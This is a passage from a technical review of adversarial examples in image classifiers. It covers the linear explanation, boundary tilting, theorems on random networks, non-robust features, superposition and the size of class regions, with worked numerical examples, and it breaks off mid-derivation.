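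An ordinary classifier learns only to separate the classes, whereas a generative model also learns what the data look like, so it might be confident only about realistic inputs. The paper tested this idea with the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), which was convenient because it classifies digits well by itself, with 0.88% errors on clean images, and because its inference procedure is differentiable, so FGSM can attack it directly. The MP-DBM did worse against FGSM than the maxout network. The paper claims only that generative training doesn't automatically protect a model, which this one failure is enough to show.

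The RBF network is the only model in the table that reacts differently. For each class, its output has the form

$$p = \exp\big((x-\mu)^\top \beta\,(x-\mu)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre and $\beta$ makes the exponent more negative as $x$ moves away from it. Where a linear unit responds more and more strongly the further an input goes in the right direction, this one responds only near one point. It still got 55.4% of the attacked images wrong. But its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images, so a simple threshold on confidence would have caught most of them.

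The paper describes RBF networks as "naturally immune" in this sense, and the contrast supports the idea that linear responses cause the other models' high confidence. But the maxout and RBF networks also differ in their output layers. The maxout network uses a softmax, so with ten classes its largest probability can't fall below 10%, while the RBF outputs are separate exponentials that can all be close to zero together. This difference accounts for some of the gap between 97.6% and 1.2%. The attack was also designed only to change the answer, and an attacker who knew about a confidence threshold would have tried to raise the confidence too.

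The RBF network was not a usable classifier either. Its units do not tolerate even modest transformations of the input, so it generalises poorly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried to combine resistance to the perturbations with better generalisation by building deeper networks from RBF and other quadratic units. Every version with enough inhibition to resist the perturbations had a high error on its own training data. They concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb, and that better optimisation methods, able to train less linear models, might solve the problem.

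## Tests of the linear explanation

Later work has challenged all three premises of the linear explanation: that high-dimensional inputs make a classifier vulnerable, that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples, and that trained networks are close to linear around an image.

### Whether a higher dimension makes things worse

The 2014 derivation showed that a perturbation can shift a linear unit's response by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of input values $n$. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the response, $w\cdot x$, is also a sum of $n$ terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, the response also grows in proportion to $n$, so the ratio of the shift to the response stays constant.

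They tested this with a linear support vector machine on MNIST images of 3s and 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Both norms amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so multiplying the dimension by 51 did not make the classifier easier to attack.

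Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) reached a different answer for neural networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They agree that the 2014 derivation gets the growth rate wrong, but their reason is that the average weight size $m$ doesn't stay fixed as $n$ grows. Before training, programmers usually draw the weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. A typical weight then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the shift $\varepsilon m n$ grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt n$.

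They proved that the same holds for whole networks. To a first approximation, the best max-norm attack raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient. In a ReLU network with freshly drawn weights, each entry shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the sum grows like $\sqrt n$. This is true of fully connected and convolutional networks alike and hardly depends on their architecture, because the scaling of the weights exactly offsets the number of paths from input to output. (The proof does not cover residual networks, whose layers add their input back to their output.)

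Much of the disagreement is about how the weights scale. Suppose that all $n$ weights have the same size and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The larger $n$ in this table corresponds to a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a common input size for ImageNet networks.

| What stays fixed as $n$ grows | Size of each weight | Largest shift at $n = 784$ | Largest shift at $n = 150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of each weight | 0.05 | 3.92 | 753 |
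| The Euclidean norm, $\lVert w\rVert_2 = 1$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | 2.8 | 38.8 |
| The sum of absolute weights, $\lVert w\rVert_1 = 1$ | $1/n$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The 2014 argument assumes fixed weights, while the weights of a freshly initialised network have a roughly fixed Euclidean norm. The support vector machine behaved more like the bottom row, because interpolation had turned each pixel into a patch of near-copies, and the classifier could compute the same thing as before by dividing each old weight among the copies.

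The shift also has to be compared with the response it must overcome. Leaving out any constant term, a linear unit changes its answer once $\varepsilon$ exceeds

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}$$

If the pixels' contributions to $w\cdot x$ mostly have the same sign, the numerator grows as fast as the denominator, and Tanay and Griffin are right that dimension makes no difference. If the contributions mostly cancel, the numerator grows more slowly by a factor of $\sqrt n$, and the necessary $\varepsilon$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$. Higher dimension therefore makes a classifier more vulnerable if its response to an ordinary image is only a small part of what its weights could produce. This is almost always true of random weights, but whether it is true of trained weights is an empirical question.

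Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the linear explanation by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256, and training a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradient sum grew in line with $\sqrt n$, and the networks became more vulnerable. Dividing the weights among the copies, as the support vector machine did, would have avoided this, but ordinary training didn't produce that solution. Training on PGD examples weakened the growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The growth was much the same on a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs, which the team shrank from 256 by 256 pixels instead of enlarging them.

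These attacks were tiny, at 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of one step in an 8-bit image. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the slope very close to an image, but weaker evidence about budgets like 8/255, which is about forty times as large. For attacks this small, the dimension premise holds in a weaker form. Vulnerability grows like $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, and this growth comes from how people initialise and train networks, not from high dimension as such.

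Other arguments attribute adversarial examples to the data. If images were spread evenly over something like a high-dimensional sphere, even a small region of errors would lie close to most images, whatever the classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, reviews this argument and concludes that it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that real images are not spread out in this way. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so higher resolution ought to make classification easier.

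### Whether linear behaviour is enough

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has thousands of inputs and no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated new images perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left and nearly equal on the right.

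An attack on this classifier changes the image in the direction of the weights, which brightens or darkens the whole right half. An image on the decision boundary has a grey right half, and a person would also place it between the classes. Changing it further in the same direction produces a real member of the other class. The classifier has 10,000 input values and a perfectly linear response, so it meets every condition of the 2014 argument, yet the attack only finds images that really have changed class.

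A theorem in Petersen and Zech (2025), *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, identifies what is missing. Suppose that a person's judgement also follows a linear rule, with weights $w^*$, while the classifier has learned the weights $w$. An adversarial example is then an input that crosses the learned boundary without crossing the true one. A correctly classified $x$ has one directly across the learned boundary if

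$$\frac{|w^*\cdot x|}{\|w^*\|_2} \;>\; \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. The left side is the distance from $x$ to the true boundary. On the right is the distance to the learned boundary, multiplied by $|\cos\theta|$ because only that share of the step brings the input closer to the true boundary. If the two rules are the same, both sides are equal and the condition fails, however large $n$ is. If the learned weights are at right angles to the true ones, the right side is zero and the condition always holds (unless $x$ is exactly on the true boundary).

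In the half-image problem the classifier had learned the true rule, so there was no gap between its boundary and the true one for an attacker to use. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of sufficiency. The 2014 paper claims both that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples and, more boldly, that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause them. The first claim still holds, but the second needs a further premise about why the learned weights differ from the true rule.

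### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation includes such a premise. Images vary a lot in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others. Training data barely constrain how a classifier responds along a direction in which they hardly vary, so the decision boundary can tilt in that direction until it passes very close to the data, while the classifier still labels them correctly.

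A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Each input is a pair $(u, v)$, where $u$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and $v$ is almost always within 0.03 of zero. The true label depends only on the sign of $u$, so the true boundary is 1 away from a typical cat at $(1, 0)$. A classifier with weights $(0.1, 0.995)$ relies mostly on $v$ and gives the typical cat a score of 0.1. Ordinary variation in $v$ changes that score by at most about 0.03, so the classifier gets practically every cat and dog right. But its boundary is only 0.1 away from the cat. A step of length 0.11 straight towards the boundary leads to $(0.989, -0.109)$, where the score is −0.01 and the classifier answers "dog", although $u$, the feature that makes the input a cat, has fallen by only about 1%.

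In two dimensions, a random step of about that length would also cross the boundary fairly often. In thousands of dimensions, a random step almost never points in a direction that would cross it, so tilting is consistent with the resistance to random noise that Szegedy and colleagues found.

For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin derived how many labels change when the boundary tilts. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of the data along the tilting direction divided by their standard deviation across the original boundary. Tilting from an angle of $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes a fraction

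$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan(r\tan\theta_2) - \arctan(r\tan\theta_1)\Big]$$

of the labels. With $r = 0.001$, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of them.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the classifier's tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the half-image pictures with pure noise, which made 2.5% the lowest achievable error on new images. With regularisation, a linear support vector machine misclassified some training images, and its weights stayed within 3° of the difference between the class averages, which is the true rule here. Without regularisation, it classified every training image correctly, including the noise, by using accidental low-variance patterns. Its weights were 87° away from the true rule, and barely visible, meaningless-looking perturbations could change its answer. Both classifiers were linear and had the same number of inputs, so neither property can explain the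 difference.

On the MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle between the learned weights and the difference of the class averages rose from 4° under the strongest regularisation to 83° under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a non-linear version of the same tilting, because their adversarial perturbations, like those of the overfitted linear classifiers, are faint, full of fine detail and unlike any feature of either class.

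The link between tilting and overfitting is less secure than the geometric account of tilting. A classifier trained on MNIST images with every pixel rescaled to the same variance had a test error of only 1.2%, lower than the 2.7% of the earlier classifiers, but its tilt angle was about 86°. An attacker could change its answer by altering pixels around the edge of the picture, without touching the digit. So a classifier can generalise well and still be badly tilted. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different halves of MNIST, since those networks should overfit to different accidental patterns. Tilting could still explain the transfer if both networks use the same low-variance directions because those directions help with classification. Later accounts based on learned features develop this idea.

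### Theorems about random networks

The remaining premise is that deep networks respond almost linearly. Proving this for a trained network is very hard, but before training the weights are random, and mathematicians can prove a good deal about what a typical network then computes. The theorems below concern networks with a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. For convenience, we scale the input $x$ so that a typical entry has size 1 and the whole input has Euclidean norm $\sqrt n$.

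In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for any fixed input and almost any random weights, following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, flips the output's sign. For an input of 784 values, that distance is about one twenty-eighth of the input's norm, times a factor the theorem does not specify. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including ones for which a perfectly robust classifier exists, so the vulnerability comes from the network and not, as in the sphere arguments, from the data.

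Their proof shows that the gradient stays large everywhere within that distance. Moving the input switches some units off, but the remaining units still pass changes on from layer to layer. The output starts close enough to zero that an attacker who keeps following the gradient downhill must cross zero. The argument requires the gradient to stay large but not to keep pointing in the same direction, so the network does not have to be linear.

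Straightness enters with Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has $k$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x)$$

The weight vectors $w_j$ are random with length close to 1, each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 at random, and $\psi$ is the response curve of a unit. For smooth $\psi$, the proof combines three estimates, all of which hold with high probability:

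- The output $|f(x)|$ is at most about 1, because the $k$ terms largely cancel.
- The gradient has a length of about 1, whatever the dimension.
- The second derivative in any direction is at most about $1/\sqrt n$, again ignoring logarithms.

To change the sign of $f(x)$, an attacker must move the input a distance of roughly $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, which is a constant. Over a distance $R$, the gradient changes by at most about $R/\sqrt n$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $R = 1$, this is about 1%, so the gradient at the starting point closely approximates the gradient along the whole path, and one step is enough.

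"Nearly linear" in these proofs therefore means that the gradient barely changes over the distance the attack has to cover, but the function can be very complicated over distances comparable to $\sqrt n$, the norm of the input. Bubeck and colleagues extended the result to ReLU units, whose slopes jump, provided the hidden layer is somewhat wider than the input. In simulations with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the output's sign for all 10,000 random inputs once $n$ and $k$ were both above 50. They describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

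Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the same for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, again using the fact that the functions are close to linear. They also proved that depth can undo the effect. If the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, some random ReLU networks compute a nearly constant function, and a constant function has no adversarial examples. The proof for fixed depth requires extremely wide layers. The narrowest layer's width must exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, where the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers, and no real network comes close to this. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* covers convolutional networks, for which Daniely and Schacham had conjectured a similar result.

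It is unclear how much of this applies to trained networks. A random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no correct answers to change, and any change in the output's sign counts as a successful attack. Its output is close to zero because its terms cancel, whereas training favors weights that make the terms add up on real images. The proofs also require the weights to be independent, but training makes them depend on the data and on one another. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

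Daniely and Schacham ran one small experiment on trained networks. They trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, scaled every image to a norm of 28, and searched for adversarial examples by gradient descent. For most of the 1,000 images, they found one within a distance of a few units, the scale the theorem predicts. This supports the claim about distance but doesn't test whether the networks were linear.

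### Measurements on trained networks

The evidence that trained networks are nearly linear is strong for very small perturbation budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different defences and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, a little more than one 8-bit step. The average size of a network's input gradients almost entirely predicted its vulnerability, whichever defence it had. Penalising large gradients during training also gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on PGD examples. If the loss curved much within that budget, penalising its slope at the clean image should have protected networks less well than training on PGD examples, because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

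The linear approximation fails for larger perturbations. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, computed adversarial examples directly from the linear function that a trained network applies around an image, and used them for adversarial training. On MNIST, the resulting networks were as robust as ones trained with 40-step PGD up to a perturbation of 1.2% of the image's Euclidean norm, and as robust as ones trained with three-step PGD up to 2%, but less robust beyond that. Shifting every value by 8/255, a standard perturbation budget, changes an image whose values are typically around 0.5 by about 6% of its norm. This comparison is rough because it crosses datasets, but it suggests that standard budgets extend past the region where a linear approximation is reliable.

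In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the decision boundaries of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each trained on CIFAR-10 once normally and once adversarially. They chose 100 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten per class. For each image, they used an optimiser to find the nearest point on the decision boundary, then repeated the search in directions at right angles to all those already found, until they had 50 directions. They also tried 100 random mixtures of these directions to see whether the boundary was further away between them.

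A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.5 in any one of the first ten directions fooled the normally trained network on every image. That is less than a third of the norm of a uniform shift of 8/255. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as the team added directions, and it mostly stayed small in the directions between them. Adversarial training moved the boundary outwards. At the same norm, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was still 65% in the worst direction and 87% in the tenth, compared with 91% on clean images.

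These results are hard to reconcile with isolated pockets, as Paiton and colleagues conclude. The size of the nearby region is still somewhat uncertain, because fifty directions are few among 3,072 and the reported distances leave out every random mixture in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values. For the normally trained network, this sometimes excluded more than half of the mixtures, which makes the boundary look closer than it is on average.

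The 50 directions are also evidence against exact linearity. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine flat boundaries around any image, one for each wrong class. Once a search has used up the directions that lead to those boundaries, every remaining direction runs parallel to all nine and never reaches one. Apart from complications at the limits of the pixel range, the search would have to stop after nine directions. These networks' boundaries must therefore bend considerably within the distances searched.

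Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature on 50 of the images. They used networks with smooth units, since the boundary of a ReLU network is flat except at the joints between its pieces. The boundary curved much more in the directions that the search had found than in random directions. This fits the result of Fawzi and colleagues, which requires the boundary to curve only a little in random directions. Architecture had little effect on curvature, but training method had a large one, with flatter boundaries in the adversarially trained networks.

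### Why more robust networks can be more linear

Adversarial training makes networks more linear, whereas a defence should make them less linear if excessive linearity makes them vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) raised the related objections that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are not more robust.

Two defences try to flatten the loss, on the idea that this might make networks more robust. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed penalising the curvature of the loss during training, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. Qin and colleagues, in *Adversarial robustness through local linearization*, penalised the gap between the loss and its linear approximation around each image.

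The second-order expansion of the loss shows why this can work:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker can raise the loss through the slope or through the curvature, so a robust network needs both to be small. A network with no curvature can be very robust or very fragile, depending on its slope.

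Suppose the correct logit exceeds the runner-up by 2 in each of three networks, and an attacker has a max-norm budget of 8/255. In the first two networks, this lead is an exactly linear function of the pixels. The absolute entries of its gradient add up to 100 in the first, so the attacker can reduce the lead by 3.1 and change the answer. They add up to 20 in the second, so the attacker can reduce the lead by only 0.6 and the answer stays the same. In the third network, the gradient is zero at the clean image, but the lead curves downwards and has dropped by 3 at the edge of the budget. FGSM fails there because the zero gradient gives no attack direction, but a stronger attack succeeds. One-step adversarial training can produce this effect, called gradient masking, and a curvature penalty discourages it.

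Much of the dispute comes from using "too linear" for different properties. A network is *locally flat* if its gradient barely changes within the perturbation budget. Flatness doesn't create adversarial examples, but it makes them easy to find in one step, and easy to transfer if other networks have similar gradients. A network is *steep* if its gradient is large compared with the predicted class's lead over the other classes. When a flat network is also steep, it has adversarial examples within a small budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that steepness grows with image size. The 2014 argument depends on both properties, but its name refers only to flatness.

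Finally, a network's scores can be *unbounded*, meaning that they keep rising almost linearly far from any data. A small perturbation never gets that far, so unboundedness affects the perturbation's success less than it affects the network's confidence far from the data. For example, the RBF network of 2014 had bounded scores, and FGSM still made it misclassify many digits, but with very low confidence.

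## Other explanations of adversarial examples

The linear explanation doesn't account for why training produces weights that differ from the rule a person would use. Researchers have since looked for the reason in the data, in how networks store features, and in the size of the region of input space that a network assigns to each class.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, published in 2019 by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, attributes adversarial examples to patterns that really do predict the class. In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = \pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation of every image:

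$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so networks learn both kinds.

The paper analyses two classes of normally distributed inputs. As a small example, suppose $u$ averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, while $v$ averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate rule weights each value by its class average divided by its variance, which gives the score $u + 250v$. A typical cat scores 26, but lowering $v$ by 0.11 reduces the score to −1.5 and changes the answer to "dog". A rule based only on $u$ would be unaffected by that change, but it would classify 84% of the animals correctly instead of nearly all of them. Unlike the overfitted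 classifier in Tanay and Griffin's account of boundary tilting, this classifier has learned the best possible rule, so more data would not change it.

The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. The team trained an ordinary network, then perturbed each training image so that the network would assign it to a different class, and relabelled the image with that class. To a person, every label in the new set looks wrong. The team then trained a second network on this set alone and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

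| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class always the next one in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine, such as "dog" and "bird". The perturbations had a Euclidean norm of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet.)

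In the last row's CIFAR-10 training set, every picture of a cat is labeled "deer", so a network that had learned from the visible shapes would classify clean cats as deer and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must come from something in the perturbations that also helps with clean images.

The middle row is weaker evidence, because a perturbation can also strengthen robust features slightly. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the randomly relabelled set, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the next-class set. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result.)

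Later work has supported the experiment's result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random relabelling on five sets of medical images and found accuracy well above chance on all of them. On one set of tissue images, it was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) instead disputes the standard of usefulness, arguing that a truly useful feature should help under several training paradigms and that non-robust features do not meet this standard.

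Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class set. The first network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set.

### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that exploit a quirk of one network. The attack lowers the loss of the target network $f$ on the wrong class $t$ while also lowering the average loss of ten other networks $f_i$ on the correct class $y$:

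$$L(f, x', t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

With a max-norm budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. Training on PGD examples gave 23.7% accuracy on clean images, while training on the non-transferring examples gave 2.5%. The network trained on the non-transferring examples had learned the false labels and assigned 75.9% of clean images to the next class in the list.

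Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the two classes and tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

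In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They also pointed out that the perturbations a new network learned nothing from were the ones that didn't transfer between networks, as their account of transfer predicts.

The bugs become rarer as the perturbation budget grows. Crawford and colleagues took successful PGD attacks on one CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each perturbation changed the average output of four others, trained identically from different random seeds. They compared this change with the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. The change was less than 5% of that difference for 51.4% of the successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. So at 8/255, the usual budget, PGD almost always finds a weakness that the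 networks share. This measure can't show that the weakness comes from the data, though, because the five networks also have the same architecture.

The two kinds of adversarial example respond differently to small changes in the image. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the non-transferring examples returned to their correct class, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples stayed in the attacker's chosen class. Checking whether a small crop changes a network's prediction could therefore detect most non-transferring examples, but it would miss most ordinary attacks.

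If an attack adds the non-robust features of a dog to a picture of a cat, all the features are familiar from the training data, and only their combination is unusual. A larger perturbation can then look more normal than a smaller one. In the two-value example, lowering a cat's $v$ by 0.11 leaves it at −0.01, at least 4.5 standard deviations from either class average, so the input is easy to flag. Lowering it by 0.2 gives exactly the average dog's $v$, and the input resembles a dog whose $u$ is two standard deviations too high, which isn't very rare.

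Conflicting combinations may also occur in unaltered photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Jammers* that standard ImageNet networks misclassify 4% to 5% of validation images that adversarially trained networks get right. With the fine detail filtered out, a standard ResNet-50 classified 31.8% of these images correctly. Part of that recovery is probably a selection effect, because the network had misclassified all of these images, so altering them could not lower its accuracy.

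Non-robust features seem closely tied to the training distribution. In the medical experiments, adversarial training, which discourages models from using these features, lowered accuracy on clean tissue images from 89% to 76%. It raised accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions from 25% to 46%.

### Features that share dimensions

The second account concerns how networks store features. A layer with $d$ units can hold only $d$ features at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis proposes that networks store many more by giving them overlapping directions. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in an image and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1, the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Later layers can read feature $j$ by projecting onto its direction:

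$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is usually small because most features are absent from any given image, but an attacker can activate many of them at once.

Suppose a layer with two units represents whiskers, wheels and feathers as three directions 120° apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The dot product of any two is −0.5. An image has whiskers of strength 0.65 and no wheels or feathers, so the whisker reading is 0.65. The next layer detects whiskers if this reading exceeds 0.5. An attacker can change each strength by up to 0.1. If the features were at right angles, the attacker could only reduce the reading to 0.55. Because the directions overlap, weakening the whiskers by 0.1 and adding 0.1 of wheels and 0.1 of feathers reduces it to 0.55 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.45, and the next layer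 no longer detects whiskers. Half of the drop comes from the wheels and feathers. In a layer with hundreds of overlapping features, many small contributions can add up, much as small pixel changes do in the linear argument.

After the attack, the layer's activations are $(0.45, 0)$, the same as those of an unaltered image with faint whiskers. A detector that uses only this layer can't distinguish the two images, but one that uses an earlier layer might detect the odd mixture of whiskers, wheels and feathers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) expect such perturbations to leave the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural images are assumed to lie, because natural images do not combine features in this way.

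Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability affect each other in toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increases superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to perturbations of 10% of the input's norm, although vulnerability dipped where features had paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so the effect also ran the other way.

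In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for more robust ImageNet ResNet18s, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. But a robust network may also respond to fewer fine details, which would leave less to rebuild even if its features overlapped just as much.

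The autoencoders are also relevant to detection. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, while PGD images activated 351. Images from FGSM, a one-step attack, activated 128, so this count barely distinguishes them from clean images. None of these attacks was designed to keep the count low.

Stevinson and colleagues used a toy task in which each input contains evidence for $k$ classes and the class with the most evidence is correct. A linear network had to pass this evidence through $m$ units. With $m = k$, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With 6 classes in 2 units, PGD succeeded, and its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the direction that the interference formula predicts. This agreement is largely expected, because the predicted direction in a linear network is the gradient. The transfer result is more informative.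 When the features in the data were independent, networks with different seeds arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

They then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common kind of image classifier. When this layer had 2 units for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlap between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's effect on the other eight classes' logits. With 10 units, the correlation was only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded with 10 units, so interference between class directions in the final layer explains little about those attacks. Interference in earlier layers might explain more, but the experiment didn't measure it.

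The claim that removing superposition removes adversarial examples is based on toy models. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

### Class regions that are too large

The third account, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, starts from everything a network would confidently place in a class, including images no person would. They define the perceptual manifold of class $c$ as

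$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an image. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the log-probability of class $c$, keep the pixel values valid, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy with the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

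where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The gap was even wider on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had similarly high ratios for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of gibberish.

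These figures measure how widely the samples spread, not the region's dimension in the strict sense. If a network's probabilities vary continuously, an image with more than 90% confidence stays above 90% under small enough changes in any direction, so the region has all 3,072 dimensions even in a robust network. The samples also start as noise, which is spread almost evenly over every dimension, and they keep nearly all of that spread if a short move is enough to reach 90% confidence. The ratio of 3,060 therefore largely reflects how little a noise image has to change before the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class.

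The argument from dimension to vulnerability is that a region with more dimensions fills more of the space and so lies closer to every point. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli work this out for a randomly placed ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2$$

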